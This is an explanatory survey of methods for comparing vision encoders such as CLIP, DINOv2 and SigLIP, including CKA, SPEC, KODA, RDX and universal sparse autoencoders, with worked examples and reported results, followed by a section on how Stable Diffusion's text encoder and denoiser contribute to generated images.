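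A more direct way is to compare similarities. For n images, each encoder gives an n × n table of the similarities between every two images' embeddings. The table's size doesn't depend on the length of the embeddings, so the entry for images 3 and 8 in CLIP's table corresponds to the same entry in DINOv2's.

### One number for two tables

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) summarizes how well two such tables agree. One subtracts the row and column averages from each table K and computes the cosine between the results, treating each table as one long vector:

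$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. *RL's Razor* (2025) also gives a version that counts only pairs of images that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both encoders, so it ignores disagreements about the distance between unrelated images.

Suppose two encoders compare four photographs: a standing poodle, a standing beagle, a sitting poodle and a sitting beagle. Encoder A gives a similarity of 1 to dogs in the same posture, encoder B gives 1 to dogs of the same breed, and all other pairs get 0. The CKA of the two similarity tables is 0, which correctly indicates a disagreement but doesn't show that it concerns posture and breed. High scores are no more informative, since 0.9 could result from slight differences everywhere or from complete disagreement about one small group. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben,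 Bareeva and colleagues (2025) criticize single-number measures in general for the same reason.

CKA also depends on how large each feature's numbers are, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. Suppose a third encoder stores posture and breed in separate numbers, and its CKA with encoder B is 0.71. Multiplying its posture numbers by 3 lowers the score to 0.11, although a linear probe could still read the breed perfectly.

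### Subtracting the tables

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, keep the whole table of differences. Their method, SPEC, computes

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{n}(K_A-K_B)$$

and finds its eigenvectors, the lists of weights v for which $\Lambda v=\lambda v$. Each eigenvector gives one weight to every image, and its eigenvalue λ equals

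$$\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}v_iv_j\,\bigl(K_A[i,j]-K_B[i,j]\bigr)$$

when v has length 1. This is large if the images with large weights of the same sign are similar to each other in encoder A and not in encoder B. A strongly negative eigenvalue means the reverse.

For the dogs, in the order above, the matrix is

$$\Lambda=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}0&1&-1&0\\1&0&0&-1\\-1&0&0&1\\0&-1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

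Its eigenvalues are 1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2. The eigenvector for 1/2 is (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which separates standing dogs from sitting ones. The eigenvector for −1/2 is (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which separates poodles from beagles. SPEC therefore recovers both attributes without labels.

On real data, Jalali and colleagues display the nine images with the largest weights in each leading eigenvector. In the dog example, this would show only the standing dogs, because the sitting dogs have negative weights. The images with the most negative weights are therefore worth looking at too.

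### When an eigenvector picks out a real group

Jalali and colleagues prove that an eigenvector can isolate a group of images I under two conditions. Encoder A must separate the group from all the other images, so that the part of $K_A/n$ linking the two has a norm of at most $\epsilon_1$. Encoder B must barely group the images in I, so that the largest eigenvalue of their own block of $K_B/n$ is at most $\epsilon_2$. The weights that an eigenvector v gives to images outside the group then satisfy

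$$\|v_{\text{outside}}\|\le\frac{2\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2+\epsilon_2}}{\gamma}$$

where γ is the gap between the eigenvalue of v and the largest eigenvalue that Λ would have on the outside images alone.

This guarantee covers only large groups. Suppose encoder A gives a similarity of 1 within a group of about 1,000 images and 0 between the group and the rest, encoder B gives a similarity of 0 within the group, and the two agree about everything else. In a collection of 10,000 images, $\epsilon_1$ is 0, $\epsilon_2$ is 0.0001 and γ is about 0.1. The bound is 0.2, so images outside the group hold at most 4% of the squared weight. For a group of 100, γ is about 0.01 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the whole vector has length 1. SPEC would still find the smaller group in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. For the standing dogs, the bound is 4, and half of the squared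 weight falls on the sitting ones.

### A matrix that doesn't grow with the dataset

Computing the eigenvectors of an n-by-n matrix takes time proportional to n³, and for 70,000 images the matrix has 4.9 billion entries. SPEC avoids building it. If the similarity is a dot product of feature vectors, Λ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}C_A&C_{AB}\\-C_{AB}^{T}&-C_B\end{pmatrix}$$

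Here $C_A$ contains the average products of encoder A's features with each other, $C_B$ contains the same for encoder B, and $C_{AB}$ contains the average products of A's features with B's. A program can accumulate these averages one image at a time. With 768 features per encoder, Γ is 1,536 by 1,536 however many images there are, so the total computation grows only in proportion to n.

In the dog example, suppose encoder A's features are (1, 0) for a standing dog and (0, 1) for a sitting one, and encoder B's are (1, 0) for a poodle and (0, 1) for a beagle. Γ is then 4 by 4, however many dogs there are, and one of its eigenvectors is (1, −1, 0, 0), again with eigenvalue 1/2. The dot product of this eigenvector with each dog's four features is 1 for standing dogs and −1 for sitting ones, the same split as before.

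### Dogs, faces and surfers

Jalali and colleagues found a real version of the dog example when they compared CLIP with DINOv2 on ImageNet's dog breeds. CLIP grouped the pictures mainly by posture and DINOv2 by breed. One of CLIP's groups, for example, contained standing dogs of several breeds.

Another test of SPEC used pictures from ten ImageNet classes with class names printed over them. Written words easily mislead CLIP, so there was good reason to expect it to group these pictures by the printed word. SPEC showed that it did, while DINOv2 grouped them by what they depicted.

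On 70,000 portraits, CLIP was better than DINOv2 at grouping children but worse at grouping pictures with a second person partly in the frame. For about 120,000 everyday scenes from the MS-COCO collection, Jalali and colleagues added SwAV, an older encoder trained on images alone, to the comparison. SwAV grouped grid-like images well. CLIP grouped surfing pictures more tightly than the other two, but it was worse than both at grouping tennis pictures. The difference between CLIP and the encoders trained without text is therefore not simply that CLIP sorts by activity and the others by appearance.

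Jalali and colleagues checked some groups by averaging the embeddings of a group's top four images. They then measured how similar eight other images were to this average, four from the same group and four chosen at random. For a group of black cats that DINOv2 formed, DINOv2 ranked all four members above the random cats, while CLIP ranked some random cats above members. The check confirms that the two encoders treat the group differently, but it reuses the embeddings that SPEC started from, so it isn't independent evidence of which attribute the images share.

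SPEC also can't show why the groups differ. CLIP and DINOv2 differ in both training data and training method, and separating the effects of the two would require training both kinds of encoder on the same images.

### SPEC-diff and SPEC-align

SPEC-diff measures the distance between two encoders as the largest absolute eigenvalue of Λ, which is 1/2 in the dog example. Unlike CKA, it comes with an eigenvector that identifies the images responsible. But it measures only the largest disagreement, so two encoders that disagree about one group can have the same SPEC-diff as two that disagree about twenty groups of that size.

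SPEC-align trains one encoder to match another by adding this distance to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}+\beta\cdot\text{SPEC-diff}$$

Jalali and colleagues used it to bring CLIP closer to DINOv2, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings. They report two different sets of ImageNet accuracies.

| Where reported | CLIP | CLIP after SPEC-align | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 67.20% | 73.93% | 78.99% |
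| Appendix | 73.50% | 76.45% | 78.99% |

Either way, alignment closed a little more than half of the gap. The main text says that the alignment used ImageNet's training images, but the appendix says MS-COCO. If it used ImageNet, the extra training alone might have improved the ImageNet score. Training CLIP for equally long on the same images without the SPEC-diff term would show how much of the gain comes from alignment.

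The aligned CLIP also grouped the images differently. It grouped dogs by breed, though posture and the number of dogs still had some influence. It grouped pictures with printed words first by the object shown and then by the word.

### Groups that both encoders form

A group of images can have a large eigenvalue even if encoder B also groups them. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 beach pictures, with a similarity to each other of 1 in encoder A and 0.6 in encoder B, and 300 bicycle pictures, with a similarity of 1 in A and 0 in B. Before dividing by n, the beach group has an eigenvalue of about 1,000 − 600 = 400 and the bicycle group one of about 300, so SPEC lists the beaches first even though both encoders group them.

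Wu, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *KODA*, two of whom also worked on SPEC, raise this objection and replace the subtraction with a constraint:

$$\max_{\|x\|=1}\; x^TK_Ax\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^TK_Bx\le\epsilon$$

The solution is an eigenvector of $K_A-\lambda K_B$. KODA searches for a $\lambda$ that satisfies the constraint, while SPEC corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the beaches score 1,000 − 900 = 100 and the bicycles still score about 300, so the bicycles rank first.

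Wu and colleagues measured the ratio of $x^TK_Ax$ to $x^TK_Bx$ on pictures of animals. With the strictest constraint, the ratio was about 20 times as high for KODA's first direction as for SPEC's. KODA was likely to have the higher ratio because it limits $x^TK_Bx$ by design, but the size of the difference suggests that SPEC's leading groups often exist in both encoders to some degree.

KODA can also compare encoders on captioned images. It multiplies the image similarity by the text similarity, so two pairs count as similar only if both their images and their captions are similar. Wu and colleagues selected a group of MS-COCO pairs this way and tested how well CLIP and SigLIP matched the images to their captions. CLIP's average over six retrieval scores was 11.1 points lower on this group than on the full set, and SigLIP's was 3.9 points lower. This is better evidence than the check with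 the cats, because retrieval is a separate task. But the group's scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the group held only about 100 pairs.

### Kernel, bandwidth and reference images

Everything so far depends on how one measures similarity. The function that does so is called a kernel. SPEC accepts the ordinary cosine, but most of the experiments used the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

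whose bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart. Their similarity is 0.61 when σ is 1, practically 0 when σ is 0.1 and 0.995 when σ is 10. At either extreme, the two encoders' tables become nearly identical and the differences disappear.

A difference in the encoders' overall level of similarity is also a problem. If encoder A gives an average pair of pictures a similarity of 0.5 and encoder B gives it 0.1, the leading eigenvector will put similar weights on every picture, and the "group" will be the entire collection. This could easily happen with cosine similarities, since CLIP's are high even for unrelated photographs. Jalali and colleagues therefore choose the two bandwidths so that the largest eigenvalues of the two tables differ by less than 0.01, which should remove most of this difference.

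The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so SPEC approximates it with a finite number of random features. On MS-COCO, the groups were inconsistent with up to 3,000 and clean with 6,000. The main experiments used 2,000, so it makes sense to repeat a run with more features before relying on a group.

In Wu and colleagues' tests of KODA, the Gaussian and cosine kernels produced different groups from the same pictures. The groups varied somewhat with 2,000 reference images and were highly stable with 16,000. A group can appear only if the collection contains enough examples of it. With only four standing dogs of different breeds, for example, one couldn't tell whether an encoder groups dogs by posture.

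Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, avoid choosing a bandwidth. Their method, RDX, replaces each distance with a rank, so that an image's nearest neighbour has rank 1. It compares the ranks $r_A$ and $r_B$ of a pair with

$$\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_A-r_B}{\min(r_A,r_B)}\right)$$

where γ is a chosen constant. A pair with ranks 2 and 102 gives a fraction of −50, while ranks 500 and 600 give only −0.2, so disagreements about close neighbours count most. RDX then clusters the pairs that are much closer in encoder A. It has to store the full table, and Kondapaneni and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 images at most.

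RDX was tested on networks with known differences. In one test, two small networks were trained on ordinary and upside-down digits. One had to give a flipped 6 the same label as a normal 6, and the other had to give it a new label. RDX correctly showed that the first network mixed flipped and unflipped 6s, 7s and 9s. Methods that describe each network separately, including sparse autoencoders, mostly produced groups unrelated to the difference. The comparison did not include SPEC, so it is unclear whether RDX or SPEC is more reliable.

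### Missing information or different emphasis

If CLIP fails to group dogs by breed, its embeddings may still contain the breed in numbers that contribute little to the similarity. Kondapaneni and colleagues partly test for this by training a linear map, before they compare two encoders, that makes one encoder's embeddings agree as closely as possible with the other's, as measured by CKA. Any differences that remain are more likely to reflect information that one encoder lacks.

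They compared CLIP with a copy trained further on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. A group of maples in autumn colours appeared only in the original CLIP when they compared the two without the map, but disappeared from the results when they used it. So the retrained copy could also represent those trees but gave their colour less weight. For the dogs, a probe trained to predict breed from CLIP's embeddings would test more directly whether the embeddings contain that information.

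### Naming the groups

SPEC, KODA and RDX all return sets of pictures. A person named one set "posture" after looking at it, but its pictures may also share something else, such as a camera angle, as can happen with the top images of an SAE unit. Kondapaneni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o describe some of their groups and found the descriptions reasonable, but their prompt listed the species in the pictures, which may have influenced the answers.

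Existing labels can help. In the maple comparison with the linear map, four of the five groups specific to the retrained CLIP each consisted of nine pictures of a single species. The original CLIP's groups were more mixed, which makes sense because the retrained CLIP's extra training used a classification dataset. One of the retrained CLIP's groups showed red maples in autumn colours, and another showed silver maples, some autumnal and some green. The original CLIP grouped these pictures less tightly, so Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that it sorts maples by colour or season instead of species. But linear classifiers trained on either encoder did reasonably well on both groups, so a difference in grouping need not affect what a classifier can do.

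As with the four dogs, one could test a name such as "posture" by collecting new photographs in which posture and breed vary independently, with similar backgrounds and camera angles, and checking whether CLIP finds a standing poodle more similar to a standing beagle or to a sitting poodle. If "posture" is right, the standing beagle should usually be more similar, and the same pattern should hold for breeds that were not in the original group.

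## Which concepts do different vision encoders share?

To find concepts that vision encoders share, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) trains one dictionary on several models at once, so that each unit stands for roughly the same thing in all of them. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each encoder doesn't directly show which concepts they share, because unit 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with unit 12 in another. SPEC can show how two encoders differ, for example that CLIP groups dogs by posture and DINOv2 by breed, but it doesn't list what they have in common.

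### One dictionary for three models

The three vision models are DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The dictionary has 6,144 units. Each model has its own encoder layer and decoder layer.

1. Pick one of the three models at random, say DINOv2.
2. Use its encoder layer to turn its patch vectors into a short list of active units.
3. Use that one list, with all three decoder layers, to rebuild the vectors that each model computed for the same patches.
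4. Add up the three errors and adjust only DINOv2's two layers.

If i is the chosen model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl\|A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\bigr\|$$

where $A^{(j)}$ contains the vectors of model j, $D^{(j)}$ contains its decoder vectors, and $Z^{(i)}$ contains the unit activations computed from model i. Suppose DINOv2's encoder layer gives unit 7 an activation of 2 and all other units 0. If SigLIP's decoder vector for unit 7 is (1, 0.5), the rebuilt SigLIP vector is (2, 1). If SigLIP's real vector for that patch is (2, 1.4), the error is 0.4, and training pushes DINOv2's encoder layer towards activations that suit SigLIP too. Without these cross-model errors, the method would just train three unrelated SAEs.

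The dictionary explains 77% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in ViT's when it rebuilds them from the same model's activations. It explains less when it rebuilds one model's vectors from another's activations. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) reports averages of 61% within a model and 20% across models. Some of that shortfall comes from the method. In Zhu and Luo's comparison, a variant from *SPARC* (2025) that makes the same units active in every model reached 41% across models, though only 55% within a model. The 20% is therefore a low estimate of how much the models share.

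Zhu and Luo's own method uses one decoder shared by all the models and a private decoder for each. The shared decoder alone explains about 54% of the variance. But this score is computed from each model's own vectors, so it doesn't test whether one model's concepts predict another's, and a large dictionary could score well by reserving different units for different models. They also used the shared part of one model's vector for a picture to search for the same picture among another model's vectors. This worked up to 100 times as well as the baselines, but it still usually failed to find the right picture among 50,000. The baselines were easy to beat because they compared vectors whose entries had never been aligned.

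### How evenly a concept fires

A unit "fires" on a patch when its activation exceeds a threshold. Thasarathan and colleagues count how often unit k fires in each model, divide by the total to get the shares $p_i$, and compute the firing entropy

$$H_k=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

If a unit fires 300 times in each of the three models, the entropy is 1. If it fires 450 times in two of them and never in the third, the entropy is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. If it fires in only one model, the entropy is 0.

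More than 1,000 of the 6,144 units had an entropy close to 1. A second cluster lay around 0.6, the value expected for concepts that only two models share. Very few units scored below 0.2.

Entropy doesn't depend on where a unit fires. A unit that fired on 300 patches of fur in DINOv2, 300 patches of sky in SigLIP and 300 patches of brick in ViT would still have an entropy of 1. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often all three models fire on the same patch. For about 100 units, this happened in 50 to 80% of cases. Overall, it happened in 27% of firings for DINOv2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT, so the common core is much smaller than the entropy suggests. The most important shared units include units for the colours yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, and the open mouths of animals.

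Even a shared unit can respond to somewhat different things in each model. To check this, Thasarathan and colleagues generated a picture for each model, adjusting the picture until the unit fired as strongly as possible. For units that respond to simple shapes such as curves, the shapes were much larger in DINOv2's pictures than in the other models' pictures. For a unit that fires on brown grass, some models' pictures also contained birds.

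### Shared dimensions in 162 models

Thasarathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between how often units fire together and how much they contribute to the reconstructions. They concluded that the most important concepts are the most universal. However, both quantities increase with how often a unit fires, so some correlation would appear anyway.

A different method found almost no such relation. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models on 22,248 pictures of everyday objects without training a joint dictionary. For each model, they computed the table S of similarities between pictures and approximated it as

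$$S\approx WW^{T},\qquad W\ge 0$$

W has one row per picture and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension that gives every picture a weight, so an "animal" column has large weights for pictures of cats and horses. The rows refer to the same pictures in every model, so Mahner and colleagues matched the columns of every two models one to one and measured how closely each column's weights agreed with those of its counterparts. The most widely shared column averaged 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

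People then looked at the 64 pictures with the largest weights in a column and judged what the pictures had in common. Among the least shared columns, 78% had no recognizable theme, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared columns grouped pictures by meaning, or by both meaning and appearance. But how widely a column was shared had almost no correlation with its importance to a model's similarities (0.01). A list of shared concepts therefore leaves out much of what determines the similarities, and people can't name most of the rest.

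### Depth in DINOv2 and words in SigLIP

The few low-entropy units in the universal dictionary may show what is special about each model. Units specific to DINOv2 fired on lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, slopes rising in the background, and the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that this follows from DINOv2's training, which rewards giving consistent outputs for different crops of a picture and predicting hidden patches. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) gives further evidence of such features in DINOv2. In a dictionary of 32,000 units trained on DINOv2 alone, depth estimation relied on three kinds of cue available in a single image.

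The units specific to SigLIP responded to both objects and related writing. One fired on star shapes and on signs and bottle caps showing the word "star" or some of its letters. Another fired on musical instruments and printed musical notes. This makes sense because SigLIP learned from captions, and the caption "star" could fit either kind of picture.

Thasarathan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and they don't report what proportion of DINOv2's specific units concern depth.

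### Accidents, national symbols and feathers

In 2025, another team trained separate SAEs, each with 24,576 units, on patch vectors from layer 11 of 12 in CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP unit fired on photographs of car accidents, on crashed planes and on cartoon crashes. The team found DINOv2 units for particular details, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered accidents in every style. CLIP also had units for countries, including one that fired on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not on the Belgian flag, which looks similar to the German one. The team found no comparable units in DINOv2 and concluded that training on captions leads CLIP to group pictures that look different but mean the same.

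They also tested units by suppressing them. Suppressing CLIP's "blue feathers" unit in a picture of a blue jay changed a linear classifier's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" unit in every patch of a DINOv2 image made a segmentation probe relabel the beach as earth or water, while its labels for the rest of the picture stayed almost unchanged.

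These results are good evidence that the names "blue feathers" and "sand" are accurate. The claim about accidents is less well supported because it comes from looking through examples, and intervening on CLIP's units could not show that DINOv2 lacks the concept.

### When a concept is missing from a dictionary

An SAE doesn't necessarily give every concept its own unit. Suppose DINOv2 represents crumpled metal in photographs along (1, 0) and cartoon wreckage along (0, 1). An SAE with one unit for each direction reconstructs both perfectly, so adding a unit for accidents wouldn't improve the reconstruction. A linear probe with weights (1, 1) would still detect both kinds of picture.

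The universal SAE provides some direct evidence of this problem. Thasarathan and colleagues matched its decoder vectors with those of SAEs trained on each model alone. Only 38% of the vectors for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, although the two dictionaries in each comparison describe the same model's activations. Someone who searched only one dictionary would miss many of the concepts in the other.

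It is unclear how much of this mismatch comes from training on several models at once. Choi and colleagues found that even standard SAEs trained on CLIP with different random seeds shared only about a third of their concepts, using a stricter cut-off of 0.7. Comparing two single-model SAEs with different seeds would give the right baseline.

The universal SAE also covers only the last layer. SigLIP may detect perspective lines in earlier layers and discard them, or represent them through several units that also fire for other reasons. One could train the same depth probe on every layer of SigLIP and DINOv2 to test whether SigLIP lacks depth information. One could also train an accident probe on DINOv2's vectors for photographs and test it on cartoons. If it worked, DINOv2 would have a representation of accidents that carries over between styles, even if its dictionary lacks one.

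### Same pictures, different training

Even a real difference between CLIP and DINOv2 wouldn't show that captions caused it. CLIP trained on 400 million image-caption pairs 32 times each, or 12.8 billion examples. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, trained on 1.28 million images 300 times each, or 384 million examples. So besides having captions, CLIP saw 33 times as many examples as DINO. Comparing more released models helps little if those trained on captions also tend to have larger datasets.

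Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, separated the effects of training data and language supervision by training CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images. Both models used the ViT-B/16 design and trained for 20 passes over the data with the same main settings, but only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes on the two models recognized ImageNet classes about equally well, with 65.8% accuracy for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

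CLIP was much better than DINO at recognizing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). The released models showed a similar gap on cars (80.8% against 61.2%), so CLIP's extra training images are unlikely to explain the difference. One likely reason is that captions often name a car's make and model. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with fine distinctions in general, but DINO was slightly better on flowers (80.7% against 78.7%).

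One comparison of CLIP and DINO used pairs of pictures whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs that were similar only in CLIP shared a type of object or a piece of writing, often in different styles. Those similar only in DINO shared colours or a visual style, and DINO was less affected by changes in orientation.

Two small tests were meant to confirm this pattern. For pictures of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols more clearly. For patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO, a difference too small to show much. Both tests, like the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.5, compare raw cosines from encoders whose usual levels of similarity may differ. Dividing each difference by the encoder's typical spread of similarities would make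 the comparison fairer.

### What a language model can get from each encoder

Liu and colleagues next connected each encoder to a language model and tested each pair on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. They used Vicuna-7B for the main experiment and repeated it with the newer Qwen2-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question | CLIP, Vicuna | DINO, Vicuna | CLIP, Qwen2 | DINO, Qwen2 |
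|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in pictures | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the only large difference is in reading text, which fits the words in SigLIP's units. With Qwen2, that gap is half as large, but there is also a gap of almost four points on general questions. The encoders are the same, so the scores depend partly on how well the language model uses their output. This makes a low score poor evidence that an encoder lacks the information.

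The form of the language supervision made little difference. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a frozen Vicuna model as the text encoder lowered it to 40.5%. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared an encoder pretrained on captions with one pretrained on class labels, rather than with one pretrained without language. They then trained both encoders for the same classification task. The encoder pretrained on captions relied less on the background and more on the parts of the object that people had marked.

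The causes are less clear in Mahner and colleagues' larger collection of models. Seven CLIP models with the same design but different training data had more similar levels of universality than seven models chosen at random, so the choice of dataset seems to matter little when the datasets are all large and varied. But a network trained only on faces scored much lower than similar networks trained on varied objects (0.056 against at least 0.102). Among nine transformers trained on the same dataset, those with CLIP's objective had fewer shared dimensions than those trained on images alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a test on only nine models could easily have missed a real effect.

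### SigLIP 2 and DINOv3

*RADIO1D* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2026) compares successors of these encoders: Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's DINOv3, which learned from images alone. DINOv3's patch vectors change smoothly across a picture and follow regions such as fur or a leaf. SigLIP 2's are noisier, and three of them, at the same positions in every picture, summarize the whole image. If the original SigLIP has similar patches, the universal SAE could underestimate what SigLIP shares with DINOv2, because it counts a firing as shared only when both models respond at the same place.

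Heinrich and colleagues also compared one encoder, C-RADIOv4, before and after further training as part of a language model that accepts images. Its patch vectors resembled DINOv3's before this training and SigLIP 2's afterwards. The average similarity between patch positions, measured with CKA, fell from 0.281 to 0.035. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of two released models, because the later version started from the earlier one's weights, though the further training also used new data.

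Results from DINOv3 also suggest that an encoder may not need captions to connect words with meanings. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,561 words, names and invented words on 96 backgrounds. From each picture's embedding, they subtracted the embedding of the same picture with the letters scrambled. They averaged these differences over the backgrounds for each word, then subtracted the mean over all the words. They then checked whether a country's ten nearest neighbours included its capital, and whether a word's included its synonym.

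| Encoder | Capital found | Synonym found |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-L | 12% | 1% |
| DINOv3-H | 60% | 6% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60% | 10% |
| DINOv2-G | 0% | 1% |
| CLIP-B | 55% | 20% |
| SigLIP 2-B | 18% | 6% |
| Untrained transformer | 2% | 1% |

The two largest DINOv3 models match CLIP-B on capitals although they were never trained on captions, presumably because their training images contain a lot of writing. Size clearly matters too, since the smallest DINOv3 model finds no capitals. CLIP-B reaches 55% with a much smaller network, so captions may still make such relations easier to learn. SigLIP 2-B was trained on captions but finds few capitals. Its nearest neighbours very often include similarly spelled words, which may crowd out related ones.

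Gjølbye and colleagues then trained several of the encoders further on captioned pictures in which they had detected no writing. DINOv3-H became better at finding synonyms and grouping nouns by meaning, while the others hardly changed. Pictures without writing can't have taught DINOv3-H to read, so the extra training probably strengthened information about printed words already in its embeddings.

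## Do a generated object's attributes come from the text encoder or from the denoiser?

Given only the prompt "bear", Stable Diffusion generates a bear with a particular fur colour, posture and background. The text encoder's vectors may already contain some of these attributes, because CLIP learned which images tend to appear with captions about bears. The denoiser, which learned from images, could supply the rest.

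### Drawing from the middle of the text encoder

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, looked at the text encoder's half-finished work by having the diffusion model draw it. Normally a prompt passes through every layer of the encoder, and a final normalization step rescales the vectors before the denoiser receives them. Diffusion Lens takes the vectors $h^l$ that come out of layer l, skips the remaining layers and generates the picture

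$$I=\text{Diff}\bigl(\text{norm}(h^l)\bigr)$$

The method uses the model's own normalization, so it needs no extra training. Toker and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a 24-layer CLIP, and to DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They generated images from every fourth layer with four noise seeds each. Human annotators and GPT-4V then answered about 66,560 questions, such as whether a named object was in the image. The main results cover only prompts for which the complete model generated a correct image.

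In T5, single objects such as "a dog" appeared between layers 4 and 16. An object with a colour took until layers 16 to 20, and two objects with different colours took until layers 20 to 24. The pictures from earlier layers often had the right elements but arranged them incorrectly. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake with a cloud as decoration, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

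When a prompt contained two nouns, CLIP and T5 differed in which one appeared first in the generated images. With T5 it was more often the noun that grammatically governs the other, in about 51% of prompts whether that noun came first or second in the sentence. With CLIP it was usually the noun mentioned first (58% and 55%), whatever the grammar. Each group had only 40 prompts, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern fits the encoders' training, since T5 learned from language itself while CLIP only had to match captions to pictures. For rare animals, T5's successive layers produced an unspecified animal, then a mammal, then the right species, whereas CLIP's first recognizable picture was already close to the final one.

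The denoiser was trained only on vectors from the last layer, so these pictures are an imperfect guide to what the earlier layers' vectors contain. If the cloud is in the wrong place at layer 8, the vectors may still contain the relation in a form that the denoiser can't use. A correct picture can also mislead, since a denoiser will probably paint a banana yellow even if the vectors contain nothing about its colour.

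The method is more informative about failures. For prompts with one coloured object or a simple relation, about 80% of the failed pictures had a correct version at some earlier layer, so the denoiser could draw the correct picture and the later layers spoiled it. Other failures had no correct version at any layer. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was always black, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Among prompts with two coloured objects that usually failed, at least one object never had the right colour at any earlier layer in 70% of cases for Stable Diffusion and 40% for DeepFloyd.

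### Ratings of 1,000 nouns

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) used probes to compare the text encoder and the denoiser. It used existing ratings, from 1 to 5, of 1,000 concrete nouns on 229 attributes. A bear might get 5 for "is it dangerous?" and 1 for "is it lightweight?". For each noun, used alone as the prompt, Stable Diffusion generated 50 pictures, each in 50 denoising steps. The probes read the vectors at each layer of CLIP's text encoder and, at every denoising step, at the U-Net's bottleneck (its narrow middle layer) and output.

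Because the ratings are numbers, the probes are ridge regressions, which minimize

$$\sum_i\,(y_i-x_i\cdot\beta-c)^2+\alpha\|\beta\|^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the rating of noun i, $x_i$ is a compressed version of the model's vectors for that noun, and β and c are the trained weights and offset. The second term keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting. Braunstein and colleagues trained each probe on 800 nouns and tested it on the other 200, repeating this five times. They shuffled the human ratings 2,500 times per test to measure how often the predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones.

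Nearly all the probes passed this test, including 99.74% of those on the final latent. The probes' error was lowest after CLIP's last layer. It was higher at the bottleneck, where it hardly changed over the 50 steps, and highest at the U-Net's output, where it rose during the early steps and then levelled off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and that the diffusion process acts as a "visual decoder". They were surprised that, at every stage, attributes such as "do you love it?" were easier to predict than visible ones such as "does it have corners?".

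A second comparison concerned pairs of attributes. In the ratings, two attributes are related if nouns that score high on one tend to score either high or low on the other. In the probes, they are related if the cosine between their weight vectors is clearly above or below zero.

| Where the probes read | Related only in the probes | Related only in people's ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
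| CLIP's text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

Braunstein and colleagues interpret the rise from 3.7% to 20.2% as a sign that attributes become harder to tell apart during denoising. But the last column also rises, so the probes on the U-Net's output best match people's judgments of which attributes belong together.

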